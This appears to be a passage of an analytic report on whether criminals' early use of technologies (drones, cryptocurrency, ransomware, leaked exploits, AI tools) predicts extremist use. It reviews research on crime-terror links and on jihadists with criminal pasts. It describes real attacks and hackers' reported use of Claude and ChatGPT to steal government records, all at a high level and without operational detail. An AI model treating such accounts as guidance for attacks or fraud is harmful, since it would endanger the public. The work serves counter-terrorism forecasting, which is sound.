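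Having a similar weapon didn't lead to similar targets. Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026) summarises a study by Håvard Haugstvedt of 44 cartel drone incidents between 2017 and 2024. Most violent non-state groups, including the Islamic State, overwhelmingly attacked military and security targets, but the cartels hit civilians and private property far more often. Anyone who had used the Islamic State to forecast how cartels would use drones would therefore have misjudged the likely victims.

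Armies had large missile-firing drones long before any of this, so whether states led depends on whether those count. Ukraine turned to cheap racing drones after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. This was self-defence, not state misuse, but the cartels now seem to be learning from that war. Brookings says they have done so by watching the battlefield. The Atlantic Council cites reports that cartel members joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train with drones. Mexican and Ukrainian intelligence services were investigating these reports but had not confirmed them. Small Wars Journal (2026) likewise says that groups outside government can pick up wartime skills in volunteer and training programmes. In these accounts, the skills pass from a state at war to criminals.

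### Livestreams in Nigeria and printed guns

In northern Nigeria, criminals seem to have used TikTok before members of Boko Haram did. AFP's *Jihadists in Nigeria turn to TikTok to spread propaganda* (2025) reviewed 19 TikTok accounts of apparent jihadists and their supporters, some of whom broadcast live, answered viewers' questions and received digital gifts that they could exchange for cash. Bulama Bukarti of the Bridgeway Foundation wrote that "it started with bandits", the gangs that raid villages and kidnap for ransom in the north-west.

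He gave no date for the bandits' first broadcast, so the gap could be a few months or several years. There is also no evidence that Boko Haram copied them. A former jihadist told AFP that armed groups moved to TikTok partly because security forces had cracked down on the messaging app Telegram, and partly because TikTok was popular with young people. Either reason would explain the move without the bandits' example. An analyst told AFP that Boko Haram's rival in the same region, the Islamic State West Africa Province, still seemed to prefer polished propaganda controlled from the top. The bandits' example, if it was a signal, therefore predicted Boko Haram's behaviour better than its rival's.

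We can't tell which groups adopted printed firearms first. Plans for an almost entirely 3D-printed pistol appeared online in May 2013. In October 2019 a far-right attacker carrying homemade guns, some with printed parts, killed two people in Halle, Germany. The first use of a printed gun for profit is much harder to date, because police who seize one may not learn what its owner meant to do with it.

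### Ransomware and leaked software exploits

Criminals used ransomware long before states did. The first known scheme dates from 1989, when somebody mailed infected floppy disks to victims and demanded money to unlock their computers. States followed in May 2017 with WannaCry, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea. Both governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, which appeared the next month. Criminals were therefore 28 years ahead, or just under four if we count from CryptoLocker, the 2013 program that made modern ransomware profitable.

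NotPetya is also the clearest case of a state imitating criminals. It displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no working way to restore the files of anyone who paid. The demand disguised a destructive attack as extortion. The attackers didn't need contact with criminals to imitate them, because by then millions of people had seen what a ransom note looked like.

Both attacks spread with the help of EternalBlue, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for breaking into Windows computers. The US National Security Agency had developed it and kept it secret. An anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, and within weeks criminals were using it to hijack computers and mine cryptocurrency. NotPetya therefore combined a method that states took from criminals with one that came from a state, so its place in a timeline depends on which method the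 analyst is tracking.

More recently, a set of iPhone exploits called Coruna spread in the same direction. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) reports that the group first found parts of the set in February 2025, when a customer of a commercial surveillance company was using it in highly targeted operations. In the summer of 2025, a suspected Russian espionage group used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency.

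Surveillance companies sell mainly to governments, though Google doesn't identify this customer. Even without that first sighting, a suspected state group used the exploits several months before the criminals did. Google noticed the targeted operations first, even though a few such operations are harder to notice than a mass of scam websites, so differences in visibility probably don't explain the order. The groups used the same code, so they can't have invented it separately. Google Threat Intelligence Group says it is "unclear" how the code passed between them, but thinks its spread points to an active market in second-hand exploits.

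### Counting the cases

The table gives the earliest well-documented use by each group. A dash means that no date is established or that the comparison doesn't apply.

| Technology | Criminals | Extremists | States | Did criminals lead? | Evidence of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 2011 | 2016, perhaps 2014 | 2016 | Yes, by 3 to 5 years | None between groups; jihadists shared public material |
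| Armed commercial drones | October 2017 | December 2015 | Depends on whether military drones count | No, 12 to 22 months behind extremists | Asserted but not traced |
| 3D-printed firearms | – | October 2019 | – | Cannot be ordered | None |
| TikTok livestreams in Nigeria | Undated, before Boko Haram | By April 2025 | – | Yes, gap unknown | None; a defector gives other reasons |
| Ransomware | 1989 | – | May 2017 | Yes, by 28 years, or 4 from its modern form | Strong; NotPetya imitated it |
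| EternalBlue exploit | By May 2017 | – | Before April 2017 | No, behind a state | Strong; same code, after a leak |
| Coruna exploits | End of 2025 | – | Summer 2025 or earlier | No, roughly 4 to 10 months behind states | Strong; same code, route unknown |

Criminals adopted the technology first in three cases and later in three, and one case cannot be ordered. Compared with extremists alone, they were first twice and later once. Compared with states, they were first twice and later twice, excluding drones, where the order depends on the definition.

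The three-to-three tally is fragile. Criminals would lead four cases to two if drug smuggling counted as drone use, and trail two to three if Nigeria, where the order rests on one expert's remark, were left out. Even if the six cases that could be ordered were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for how often criminals lead would run from about 12% to 88%.

The technologies in the table aren't a random sample. People remember them because more than one kind of group used them or because the damage was spectacular. Criminal innovations that nobody else took up are missing. The Atlantic Council credits cartels with semi-submersible boats, armoured "narco tanks" and elaborate smuggling compartments in lorries. A proper count would have to record whether any extremist group adopted each of these within a set number of years. Without that count, the table can't be used to calculate a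 likelihood ratio.

The cases aren't independent either. WannaCry and NotPetya appear in both the ransomware row and the EternalBlue row, and three of the seven rows concern malicious software. All the strong evidence of learning comes from those three, probably because investigators can compare code more directly than ideas. The lack of strong evidence in the other four rows is therefore a weaker sign that nobody learned than it would be for software.

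### Why armed groups adopt or refuse a technology

The table suggests that criminals adopt a tool first when it helps them collect money from strangers, and later when it is a weapon or is very expensive to develop. But it is easy to find a pattern in six cases after seeing the results. Research on armed groups offers explanations based on other evidence, and several imply an order of adoption.

The most developed work concerns suicide bombing, a tactic that spread among militant groups from the 1980s. Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, examined both groups that adopted it and groups that never did, which avoids choosing cases in hindsight. He found that adoption depended on how much a group would have to reorganise and on its links with other groups. The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA were among the most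 successful terrorist organisations of their day, but all three failed to adopt the tactic in the short to medium term, according to FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008). Only Fatah, the PLO's main faction, ever did, almost two decades after the tactic appeared. Al-Qaeda was younger and had fewer established practices to change, and it reportedly sent members to learn from Hezbollah before it bombed two American embassies in 1998.

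On this theory, the first extremists to adopt a new tool will be those with few fixed routines and with ties to someone who already uses it. Criminals' use of the tool matters only if the extremists have ties to those criminals. The theory also implies wide differences among extremists, as between Boko Haram and its rival, so a forecast about extremists in general would be too broad to be very useful.

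In *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli re-examined the same case, corrected problems in Horowitz's research design, and concluded that the case does not support his theory. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, they object that he measured a group's flexibility by its age, when its size would be a better guide. They also argue that any explanation must include tactical incentives, especially the need to overcome an enemy with superior technology. If they are right, the group under the most military pressure should adopt a weapon first, regardless of what criminals are doing.

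That fits the drone case well. The Islamic State was fighting under American air superiority, and Rassler describes how its cheap drones challenged that superiority for a time. It also fits cryptocurrency, if the idea extends beyond weapons, since online drug dealers needed an anonymous way to be paid and a group living off local taxes did not. But an incentive is easy to find once a group has adopted something. To use one in a forecast, the analyst would have to write down beforehand which group needs the tool and why.

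Other research implies that extremists mostly copy one another. Polo argues in *How Terrorism Spreads* that ethnic and ethnoreligious groups are more likely to take up terrorism when others who share their political grievances have done so. She studies the choice to use terrorism, not the choice of technology. If groups also copy each other's tools, a jihadist group's first use of a tool would be a better warning that other jihadists will use it than criminals' use of it for fraud.

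According to a review in Small Wars Journal, the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's book *Power to the People* distinguishes closed technological revolutions, in which social, political or economic forces restrict access, from open ones, in which the public can easily get the technology. In her account, terrorists can use a technology to kill only if it is accessible, simple, transportable, concealable, effective and useful for more than one purpose. A review from the American Physical Society says she finds that ideological terrorists typically find new ways to use existing civilian technology and seldom develop their own.

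Her distinction implies two orders of adoption. In a closed revolution, states should get the technology first, and everyone else should follow when it leaks or is sold, as happened with EternalBlue and apparently with Coruna. In an open revolution, all the groups gain access at about the same time, so the order should depend on which of them have a use for the technology and are able to use it. Bitcoin was open to everyone in 2011 but hard to use, which would help to explain why terrorists adopted it so much later than drug dealers. A closed technology can also become open suddenly, and in that case an analyst would do better to watch for the leak than for the first criminal use.

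None of these theories covers how long a group takes to get from a first attempt to doing something well. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke describe four phases: flawed experiments, refinement, a breakthrough with a sharp rise in effective use, and a contest with the authorities trying to stop it. The Gaza appeal that raised $500 belongs to the first phase. A group that is ahead in that phase may not be the first to reach the breakthrough.

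How fast a group gets through the phases depends partly on knowledge that can't be written down. Broekaert and Clarke draw on Brian Jackson, who separates the explicit knowledge in a manual from the tacit knowledge that comes with practice, and on Michael Kenney, who regards practical experience as far more valuable than abstract technical knowledge. The Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had been killed. If a tool takes this kind of practice, criminals' experience with it would help extremists only if somebody who had that experience joined or taught them. Extremists wouldn't need that help with a finished product that anybody can buy and use.

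## Checking for links between criminal and extremist organisations

Criminals can pass an AI method on to extremists only if the two meet, trade or at least use the same suppliers. Scholars have counted how often terrorist groups do business with organised crime, which gives an analyst a starting point. But the counts concern drugs, weapons and money, and the dataset with the most groups covers only 1998 to 2005. They show how common contact was before generative AI existed, so they can't show whether anyone has handed over an AI method.

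It also matters whether extremists gain the use of a tool or the skill to build one. Extremists who rented the AI phone service advertised in March 2026 would lose it if the police arrested the seller, but they could keep and adapt their own version if the seller's programmer taught them to build it. Only the teaching counts as skill transfer, though the rental could do as much harm while it lasted.

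### Makarenko's continuum

The usual starting point is *The Crime-Terror Continuum* (Makarenko, 2004), which places organised crime at one end of a line and terrorism at the other, with groups moving towards the middle as they come to resemble each other. Makarenko saw money as the main reason, because fewer states sponsored terrorists after the Cold War and crime became a major source of income for terrorist groups.

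The first step is an alliance, in which the two sides stay separate and deal with each other, either once or for years. They mostly exchange goods, money or services. In the early 2000s the Camorra, the Naples mafia, supplied ETA with arms and false documents. Makarenko also lists expert knowledge among the things that terrorists seek from an ally, though someone has to teach it to them. *Technology and the Crime-Terror Nexus*, an article in a George Washington University journal, describes a deal that investigators uncovered in 2001, in which FARC paid the Irish Republican Army $2 million for demonstrations of bomb and mortar making. This deal did involve technical knowledge, but neither party was an ordinary criminal gang, although FARC also trafficked cocaine.

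At the next step, a criminal or extremist group adopts the other's tactics. In 2007 a British court convicted Younis Tsouli, an al-Qaeda propagandist, and two other men of inciting murder through the internet. They had stolen 37,000 credit card numbers with viruses and phishing, and used the money to pay for bomb-making tutorials and beheading videos. Such a group may have learned its methods from public sources, without any contact with criminals. In that case, checking for links to criminals would have given no warning.

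Criminal and extremist organisations converge when their aims begin to mix. For instance, an extremist group may put profit before politics, as the Philippine group Abu Sayyaf did when it turned to kidnapping for ransom. Its members routinely commit crimes, so they already have whatever technical skills those crimes require.

Hybrid groups, at the far extreme, pursue crime and political violence together, often in places where the state has lost control, which Makarenko calls "black holes". Techniques don't need to pass from criminals to extremists here, because both belong to the same group. If the people who run a hybrid group's frauds start cloning voices in March, the extremist organisation has had voice cloning since March, and the lead time is zero. An analyst could still use the fraud to predict that the same people will use the tool for threats or recruitment.

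In practice the steps overlap. Semmelbeck, in a doctoral dissertation on terrorist groups, describes how a group that starts by buying weapons from criminals has to learn how the illegal market works, and may become a supplier itself. A group can therefore learn from repeated trade, even when each deal involves only goods.

### How common the links are

Famous cases such as Hezbollah, FARC and the Taliban, along with some official figures, may make partnerships between terrorists and criminals seem more common than they are. In 2010 the US Justice Department associated 29 of the 63 drug-trafficking organisations on its priority list (46%) with terrorist groups, but the list consists of traffickers that threaten the United States, which are probably larger and better connected than most.

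The share is much lower among terrorist groups in general. In *Dogs and Cats Living Together*, Phillips and Schiele (2023) searched academic work, government reports and newspapers for evidence of cooperation between 395 terrorist organisations and organised crime from 1998 to 2005. They looked mainly for sustained cooperation rather than one-off dealings, and found it for 50 groups, about one in eight.

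Asal, Milward and Schoon (2015), in *When Terrorists Go Bad*, also studied 395 organisations, but asked which of them trafficked drugs. The best predictor was how well connected a group was to other terrorist groups. Religious ideology made no significant difference, but groups with an ethnopolitical ideology, which ties their cause to an ethnic community, were more likely to traffic drugs. Phillips and Schiele reused this coding and classed just under 9% of groups as involved in the drug trade.

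The coefficients in Phillips and Schiele's simplest model imply that 27 of the 34 drug-trafficking groups cooperated with organised crime, compared with 21 of the other 352, so the drug-trafficking groups account for more than half of the known partnerships. Drug trafficking therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 27 as a sign that a terrorist group has criminal partners, meaning that groups with such partners were about 27 times as likely to traffic drugs as groups without them. Some of this association may come from the way researchers find cases, since an article about a group's drug business will often name the people it deals with.

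Groups that were older, killed more people or had more terrorist allies were more likely to work with criminals, even when Phillips and Schiele left drugs out of the model. In the full model, each extra ally multiplies the odds of cooperation by about 1.4, and ten more years of existence roughly doubles them. Groups with state sponsors were also more likely to cooperate, although the researchers had expected state money to make criminal partners unnecessary, as the usual account of the nexus implies. This result is weaker than the others because it disappears when drugs are left out.

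Asal's team found that ethnic groups were more likely to traffic drugs, whereas Phillips and Schiele found some evidence that they were less likely to cooperate with criminals, after accounting for drug trafficking. Both findings can be right if ethnic groups rely on their own communities to do the smuggling. An extremist group that is good at crime may need criminals the least, so criminal income doesn't prove that a group has a criminal partner.

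Broader definitions give higher figures. Semmelbeck, reporting work done with Clayton Besaw, counts 69 of 183 terrorist groups (37%) as involved in organised crime, but this includes groups that trafficked or laundered money by themselves. Farber (2025) reviewed 82 sources and estimates that about a third of terrorist groups have some kind of financial link. The figure of one in eight is more relevant to whether criminals will pass on an AI method, because a group that launders its own money has no outside criminals to learn from.

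Forecasting for particular groups is also better than forecasting for countries. Semmelbeck trained a statistical model to tell groups involved in crime from those that were not. Given one of each, it identified the group involved in crime 91% of the time from facts about the groups, such as size and ideology, but only 71% of the time from facts about the countries where they were based. Omelicheva and Markowitz give more weight to location, especially to what the local economy offers smugglers and whether officials take part in crime. Weak states aren't the only places to look, since Phillips and Schiele found cooperation more likely in richer countries, at least after allowing for other differences between groups.

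All these counts treat a group as uninvolved if nobody has written about its involvement. Semmelbeck acknowledges that this method misses groups that are new to crime or good at hiding it. The method may also exaggerate the importance of size, age and lethality, because journalists and governments write more about large, old and deadly groups. Lone attackers and loose online communities don't appear in the data.

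The share of terrorist groups that could learn AI methods from criminal partners is probably lower than one in eight. Nobody has measured how many of these partnerships pass on technical know-how. If a third did, to use an invented figure, criminals could teach a new method to only about 4% of terrorist groups this way.

### Whether criminals want terrorists as partners

Critics doubt that the term "crime-terror nexus" describes a single thing. Broekaert and Clarke, who find the term useful, apply it to Hezbollah's work with drug networks, Abu Sayyaf's kidnappings, Mexican cartels' use of terrorist tactics, and the petty criminal pasts of Europeans who joined the Islamic State. An AI method could pass between organisations in the Hezbollah case, but the other cases don't require contact between two organisations. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, makes a similar point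 about Europe, where it sees terrorists committing organised crime themselves more than working with gangs. Many European jihadists are former criminals who still have their old contacts, but these links are between individuals rather than organisations.

Many of the links between organisations are also brief. Semmelbeck cites research by Phil Williams, who found that short deals are more common than lasting alliances because neither side can rely on an authority to enforce a bargain. If someone sells a crate of rifles and has no further contact with the buyer, the buyer learns nothing from the seller.

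Criminals have good reason to keep any contact with terrorists brief. Mark Galeotti, whom Semmelbeck quotes, wrote that organised criminals regard terrorists as "unreliable and amateurish", and as dangerous to deal with because any connection brings a much heavier police response. Chris Dishman argued in 2001 that terrorists would rather develop their own criminal skills than depend on gangs. Four years later he qualified this, saying he expected individual members of both kinds of organisation to make contact with each other as the organisations became less hierarchical.

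Helfstein (2014) offers the broadest reply to the critics, mapping 15,000 relationships among criminals, terrorists and their associates in 122 countries. Of the 2,700 people in the data, 98% belonged to one connected network. Terrorists were more central in it than almost every type of criminal except drug smugglers, and the Combating Terrorism Center, which published the study, says it gives no evidence that criminals shun terrorists. But two people can be connected through a chain of go-betweens who know nothing of each other's business, so the network doesn't show that know-how passes between criminals and terrorists.

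Phillips and Schiele's results are a better answer to Galeotti. The deadliest terrorist groups have more criminal partners, when they should have the fewest if criminals avoided anyone who attracted the police. Phillips and Schiele explain this as a trade-off between security and efficiency. Dealing with outsiders is risky, but a group under heavy pressure needs forged papers, smuggling routes and money, and may find it safer to hire professionals than to learn the work. News coverage of deadly groups could account for some of the pattern, but the bias would have to be large for the true pattern to be the reverse.

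Galeotti may still be right about most criminals. Seven groups in eight had no known partner, as we would expect if criminals were generally reluctant to cooperate, and the rest may have had unusual needs or something valuable to offer. In *Mapping Connections and Cooperation between Terrorist and Criminal Entities*, Perliger and Palmieri (2022) compared pairs of groups and found closer cooperation between those that shared a religion or came from the same region, which suggests that trust helps. An analyst therefore has little basis for expecting criminals in general to teach extremists, but may have good reason to expect a particular gang to teach a particular extremist group.

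If terrorists hire criminals mainly for support work, AI methods for laundering money or forging documents should spread through these partnerships sooner than methods for producing propaganda, which extremists tend to make themselves. This is an inference from what the groups have traded in the past, and nobody has tested it on AI.

### Anonymous online markets

*Technology and the Crime-Terror Nexus* argues that online anonymity removes much of what used to keep criminals and terrorists apart, including distrust, ideological objections and fear of detection. An arms dealer who would refuse to supply a jihadist face to face might sell to one online without knowing who the buyer is. The author calls this example hypothetical but likely.

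*Beneath the Surface* (2024), by the United Nations bodies UNICRI and UNOCT, extends the argument to cybercrime-as-a-service. It argues that a group without technical skills can now rent them. This challenges analysts' long-held assumption that terrorists pose little threat of advanced cyberattacks because they lack the skills. If the report is right, the same should hold for criminal AI services, including the one advertised in March 2026.

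The evidence for links between criminal and extremist organisations is weaker than the argument for them. UNICRI and UNOCT report clear signs that people motivated by beliefs, and not purely by money, deal with cybercriminals on the dark web. However, this group includes more than terrorists, and the researchers often struggled to establish who was behind an attack or why. A 2025 review, *The evolving nexus of cybercrime and terrorism*, finds that terrorists and cybercriminals use many of the same tactics and much of the same infrastructure, but that terrorists' direct involvement in cybercrime for profit appears limited.

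The best-known purchases involve guns. Broekaert and Clarke report that attackers in Paris in 2015 and Munich in 2016 allegedly used weapons from darknet markets. They quote an official who said after the Munich attack that such markets made guns available to "people with no connection to criminals". If the official is right, buyers could use these markets to get guns without the criminal contacts they would once have needed.

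Applying the evidence on guns and hacking tools to AI is an inference, though a plausible one, since criminals sell AI tools through many of the same channels. But selling a tool to beginners achieves little if it doesn't help them much, which seems true of the "dark AI" chatbots that Hughes and colleagues studied.

Broekaert and Clarke expect cooperation between extremists and criminals to depend on what a partner adds, how risky the dealings are, how well each side can manage alone, and which side has the stronger bargaining position. New technology can shift these factors towards or away from cooperation. In 2024 and 2025, police in several European countries uncovered a network that Hezbollah had built, without a gang's help, to buy drone parts through front companies. But in May 2025 Danish police arrested a man with links to the gang Loyal to Familia, on suspicion of buying three drones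 for Hamas to use in an attack. Hamas could have bought such drones in a shop, so if the allegation is true, he was probably useful because the authorities weren't watching him for terrorism.

Something similar could happen with AI. An extremist who can download a suitable open-weight model doesn't need a middleman, but one who wants a leading model and expects its developer to ban him has a reason to get access through someone else. Criminal contacts should therefore matter most for the tools that companies control most tightly.

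Online markets may well make it easier for extremists to get criminal tools, but they also make known links to criminals less useful for predicting who will get them. If the seller doesn't know the buyer, an extremist with no criminal contacts can buy as easily as one who has them, and investigators have no relationship to observe. An analyst who believes that anonymous sales are the main route should spend less time mapping contacts between organisations and more time finding out whether the product works, what it costs and how much skill it takes to use.

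### Which links justify expecting transfer

A link is weak evidence that an AI method passes from criminals to extremists unless the criminals involved already use it successfully, because they can't pass on a skill they don't have. The analyst should also confirm that the link existed before the extremists took up the method. Her forecast then depends on the kind of link and on who has it.

| Link observed | Whom the forecast covers | What to expect |
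|---|---|---|
| Someone with the skill trains the group's members or works for it | That group | Use of the method, and later changes to it |
| One organisation commits both the crimes and the political violence | That organisation | It already has the method, so there is no lead time |
| The group repeatedly buys an AI service from the same seller | That group | Continued use while the seller stays in business; skill only if the seller also teaches |
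| A go-between buys one AI tool for the group | That group and that tool | A trial; no reason to expect other methods |
| A close extremist ally already uses the method | The ally's partners | A higher chance of use, even without criminal contacts |
| The group traffics drugs but has no known technical contacts | That group | Probably a criminal partner; no change to the AI forecast until that partner is found using the method |
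| Extremists and criminals use the same online market | No particular group | No change without evidence of a purchase |
| Both use the same method, with no known contact | No particular group | No transfer; look for a common cause, such as a new model |

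## Checking whether people carry criminal skills with them

An extremist group can gain criminal skills from recruits who are former criminals, without dealing with any gang. Such recruits have been common in Europe. German police reported that of 669 people who left Germany to fight in Syria, two-thirds had police records and a third had convictions. Belgium's federal prosecutor said that half of his country's jihadists had criminal records before they left. Basra, Neumann and Brunner (2016) cite both figures in *Criminal Pasts, Terrorist Futures* and argue that gangs and jihadist groups now recruit from the same pool of people.

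If people carry criminal skills with them, a fraudster who has learned to clone voices could join an extremist group and use the skill there. Analysts would then need to watch which criminals are turning to extremism, as well as which organisations trade with each other.

### Seventy-nine jihadists with criminal pasts

Basra and colleagues at King's College London built a database of 79 men from Belgium, Britain, Denmark, France, Germany and the Netherlands. All of them had criminal histories before they turned to extremism, had been active as jihadists since 2011, and had fought abroad, tried to, or been involved in terrorism in Europe. The researchers used newspapers, court documents and government reports, and checked entries with current and former counter-terrorism officials. They excluded more than 30 people because their histories were too incomplete. Because the database includes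 only men with criminal pasts, it can't show what share of jihadists have one.

There is evidence that a criminal past made it easier for some terrorists to get weapons, avoid police attention and use violence. Omar el-Hussein, a former gang member, killed two people in Copenhagen in February 2015. He used a rifle stolen in a home robbery for his first attack, then met old gang associates, who probably supplied the ammunition for his second. Amedy Coulibaly, who killed five people in Paris in January 2015, bought guns from a dealer who did not know he was a terrorist. The network behind the attacks in Paris that November and in Brussels in March 2016 rented safe houses using forged papers, which came from a workshop that supplied people traffickers.

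Recruits mostly bring criminal contacts rather than criminal skills. Only three of the 79 men had experience of forging documents or stealing identities before they radicalised. The Paris and Brussels attackers didn't learn forgery, but they knew people who could put them in touch with a forger. Similarly, a recruit whose friends run AI-assisted frauds might get his group a tool or an account without knowing much about AI himself.

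The men also tended to raise money in ways they already knew. Saïd Kouachi, one of the gunmen who attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, traded in counterfeit goods before and after he began planning violence. A British man with robbery convictions paid for his journey to Syria with further robberies. This pattern is probably the best reason to expect AI skills to carry over, since someone who lives off AI-assisted fraud would probably continue it after joining an extremist group. The police might not notice that the fraud had a new purpose, because the methods would stay the same.

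But better fraud wouldn't help most plotters much, because few plots seem to have depended on a skilled fraudster. Basra and colleagues cite research by Emilie Oftedal on 40 jihadist plots in Europe between 1994 and 2013. Three-quarters of the plots cost less than €9,000, and nearly three-quarters drew at least some of their money from legal sources.

Only 6% of the 79 men, or about five, had a known history of credit card fraud or identity theft, the offences closest to today's AI-assisted fraud, though the researchers think the true figure is higher. A British court jailed one man in the database, Junaid Hussain, in 2012 for hacking the email account of a former adviser to Tony Blair, and he later became the Islamic State's best-known hacker. His case shows that people can carry hacking skills from crime into extremism, but most of the others came from street crime.

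### What prisoners learn from one another

At least 45 of the 79 men had been in prison before they radicalised, and 14 of them embraced jihadism there. Eight of those 14 later took part in a plot in Europe, compared with 22 of the other 65. Basra and colleagues describe the men who radicalised in prison as significantly overrepresented among the plotters. But with numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

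The prison cases that Basra and colleagues describe in most detail show extremists teaching criminals, though prison is also an obvious place for criminals to teach extremists. Coulibaly, while serving a sentence, told *Le Monde* in 2008 that prison was the best "school of crime". He spent seven months on the same wing as Chérif Kouachi, Saïd's brother, and an al-Qaeda recruiter mentored them both. Harry Sarfo, jailed in Germany for robbing a supermarket, met a convicted jihadist in his first week who gave him religious books and worked through them with him every day. Coulibaly and Sarfo came away with new beliefs and contacts rather than new techniques.

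AI methods also go out of date faster than most criminal skills. Coulibaly and Chérif Kouachi met in 2007 and didn't attack until January 2015. A contact who could supply guns would still have been useful after that long, but someone imprisoned from 2019 to 2026 would have missed ChatGPT's release and all its development since. Because prisons restrict access to computers, inmates can discuss AI-assisted fraud more easily than they can practise it. El-Hussein, by contrast, attacked two weeks after his release, so a skilled offender who radicalised during a short sentence might leave prison with knowledge that was still current.

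### Comparing terrorists with other people

The fact that many terrorists have criminal records doesn't by itself show that criminals are more likely than other people to become terrorists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of a million young men become jihadists and that 60 of those 100 have criminal records. If 600,000 of the million have records, then records are equally common among jihadists and everyone else, and having one doesn't help predict who will become a jihadist. If only 100,000 have records, men with records are 13.5 times as likely as other men to become jihadists, though 99,940 of the 100,000 still don't.

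A higher rate still wouldn't prove that crime leads to terrorism. Unemployment or a violent neighbourhood might lead to both, and the police may be more likely to catch a terrorist they already know as a thief.

Dutch researchers have used official registers to make the missing comparisons. About two-thirds of terrorism suspects in the Netherlands had been in trouble with the police before, often for fairly common offences, according to NSCR, a Dutch crime research institute. *From Crime to Terrorism* (Rodermond and Thijs, 2022) compared terrorism suspects with the general population and with people suspected of ordinary crimes, and found that they resembled the ordinary suspects. *How unique are terrorist suspects* (2022) compared them with their siblings, who share much of their background. The terrorism suspects had more often been suspected of earlier crimes, and were less often married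 or employed.

The comparison with siblings suggests that family background doesn't fully explain the link with crime, though losing a job could still push one sibling towards both crime and extremism. The resemblance to ordinary suspects is less helpful to an analyst, because if the two groups have similar backgrounds, she can't use them to predict which fraudsters will turn to terrorism.

Schuurman and Carthy (2025) found in *Citizens, Extremists, Terrorists* that violent extremists were more likely than the general population to have previously committed non-violent crimes, but non-violent extremists were less likely. This weakens the case for expecting former fraudsters to produce an extremist movement's AI propaganda, since making propaganda is non-violent work. However, non-violent crime covers much more than fraud, and a movement may need only one capable person.

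### Whether a criminal past predicts violence or competence

Among extremists, a criminal past seems to predict violence. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, maintains PIRUS, a database of people who radicalised in the United States. START found that people in the database with a criminal past were 1.85 times as likely as the others to commit violent extremist acts. Its *Comparing Violent and Non-Violent Offenders* (2023) also lists earlier crime among the factors that raise the risk of violence, along with poor work histories, mental illness and acting alone.

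People who are willing to use violence aren't necessarily good at it. START's *Mass Casualty Extremist Offenders with U.S. Military Backgrounds* (2023) examines which extremists planned or carried out attacks meant to kill or injure at least four people. The odds of being in this group were 1.26 times as high for extremists with a criminal past as for those without one, and 2.41 times as high for those with a military background as for those without one. Plots involving people with military backgrounds reached four casualties in 20% of cases, compared with 13% for other plots. Military service gives people practice with weapons and planning, whereas a criminal past may include only crimes such as theft that don't teach those skills.

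Success is an imperfect measure of competence, because a capable attacker may fail if the police are watching him. Since 11 September 2001, violent Islamist offenders in the United States have succeeded about 21% of the time and violent domestic extremists about 58%. START suggests that the gap could reflect differences in law and police resources as well as skill. People with criminal records might also be more experienced but easier for the police to notice.

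Hagy and McBride (2026), in *Domestic Terrorism and Histories of Violence Perpetration*, studied attacks by 319 people in the United States between 2001 and 2020, excluding Islamists. Neither a criminal record nor time in prison was significantly related to whether the attacker killed or injured anyone. Attackers who had been in prison killed or injured someone in 57 of 150 cases (38%), compared with 80 of 169 (47%) for those who had not. The researchers filled in missing information with the most typical value, which can hide real differences. They also couldn't include the people behind 237 of the 599 attacks in that period, because nobody had identified them.

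Attackers with gang ties were the exception. Eleven of the 15 with known ties to street gangs killed or injured someone, compared with 126 of the other 304. Six of the seven with ties to prison gangs did so. But Hagy and McBride tested nine factors, which made it more likely that one would look important by chance. Neither gang result is statistically significant after a standard correction for this. The results are still a reason to ask whom an offender worked with, as well as whether he has a record.

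Researchers disagree about how useful former criminals are to terrorists. Basra and Neumann wrote in 2017 for the Combating Terrorism Center that criminal skills had made attackers in Europe more effective, though they acknowledged many gaps in the evidence. *European Jihad*, a study of 326 European jihadists by the Bratislava think tank GLOBSEC, concludes that the former criminals among them had been relatively unsuccessful and brought few skills. The project was funded by a Philip Morris grant programme against illegal trade, which would have gained more from a finding that criminals make terrorists more dangerous.

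Separating skills from contacts resolves part of the disagreement. An unsuccessful drug dealer may have little to teach but still know someone who sells guns. An analyst forecasting AI misuse should therefore find out both what a recruit has practised and whom he knows. She should change her forecast if he has run online frauds for several years, but not because he has a record for assault.

### Knowledge from manuals and knowledge from practice

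How much a criminal teacher adds depends on whether people can learn a technique from written instructions or only through practice. In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) called knowledge from written instructions *techne* and knowledge from practice *mētis*. He argued that the internet gave Islamist militants plenty of techne but was a poor way to spread mētis, and that this was probably one reason al-Qaeda had not made better use of the internet for training.

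The doctors behind the failed 2007 car bombings in London and Glasgow show that education can be of little help without practice. Their case appears in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), which draws on five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain. Militants there got technical knowledge from manuals, and some also learned from experienced people at training camps.

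A language model can supply much of the technical knowledge (techne) that people once got from manuals or criminal acquaintances. Unlike a manual, it can also answer questions and explain the material in the user's own language. Some attackers already turn directly to AI. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) lists attacks in Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Tumbler Ridge, and at Florida State University, as cases with documented AI use. The list doesn't show how much AI helped, but an attacker who can ask a chatbot has less need to know a criminal. If extremists increasingly learn this way, checking their criminal contacts will miss more of them.

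AI may also be replacing some practice. Neves describes a small group of hackers who used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records, in a theft that became public in February 2026. Researchers considered the hackers fairly unskilled and found no sign of state backing. Agents could replace more practice, because they can try a step, detect that it failed and try another. For work done entirely on a computer, they can do the trial and error that users once had to do themselves.

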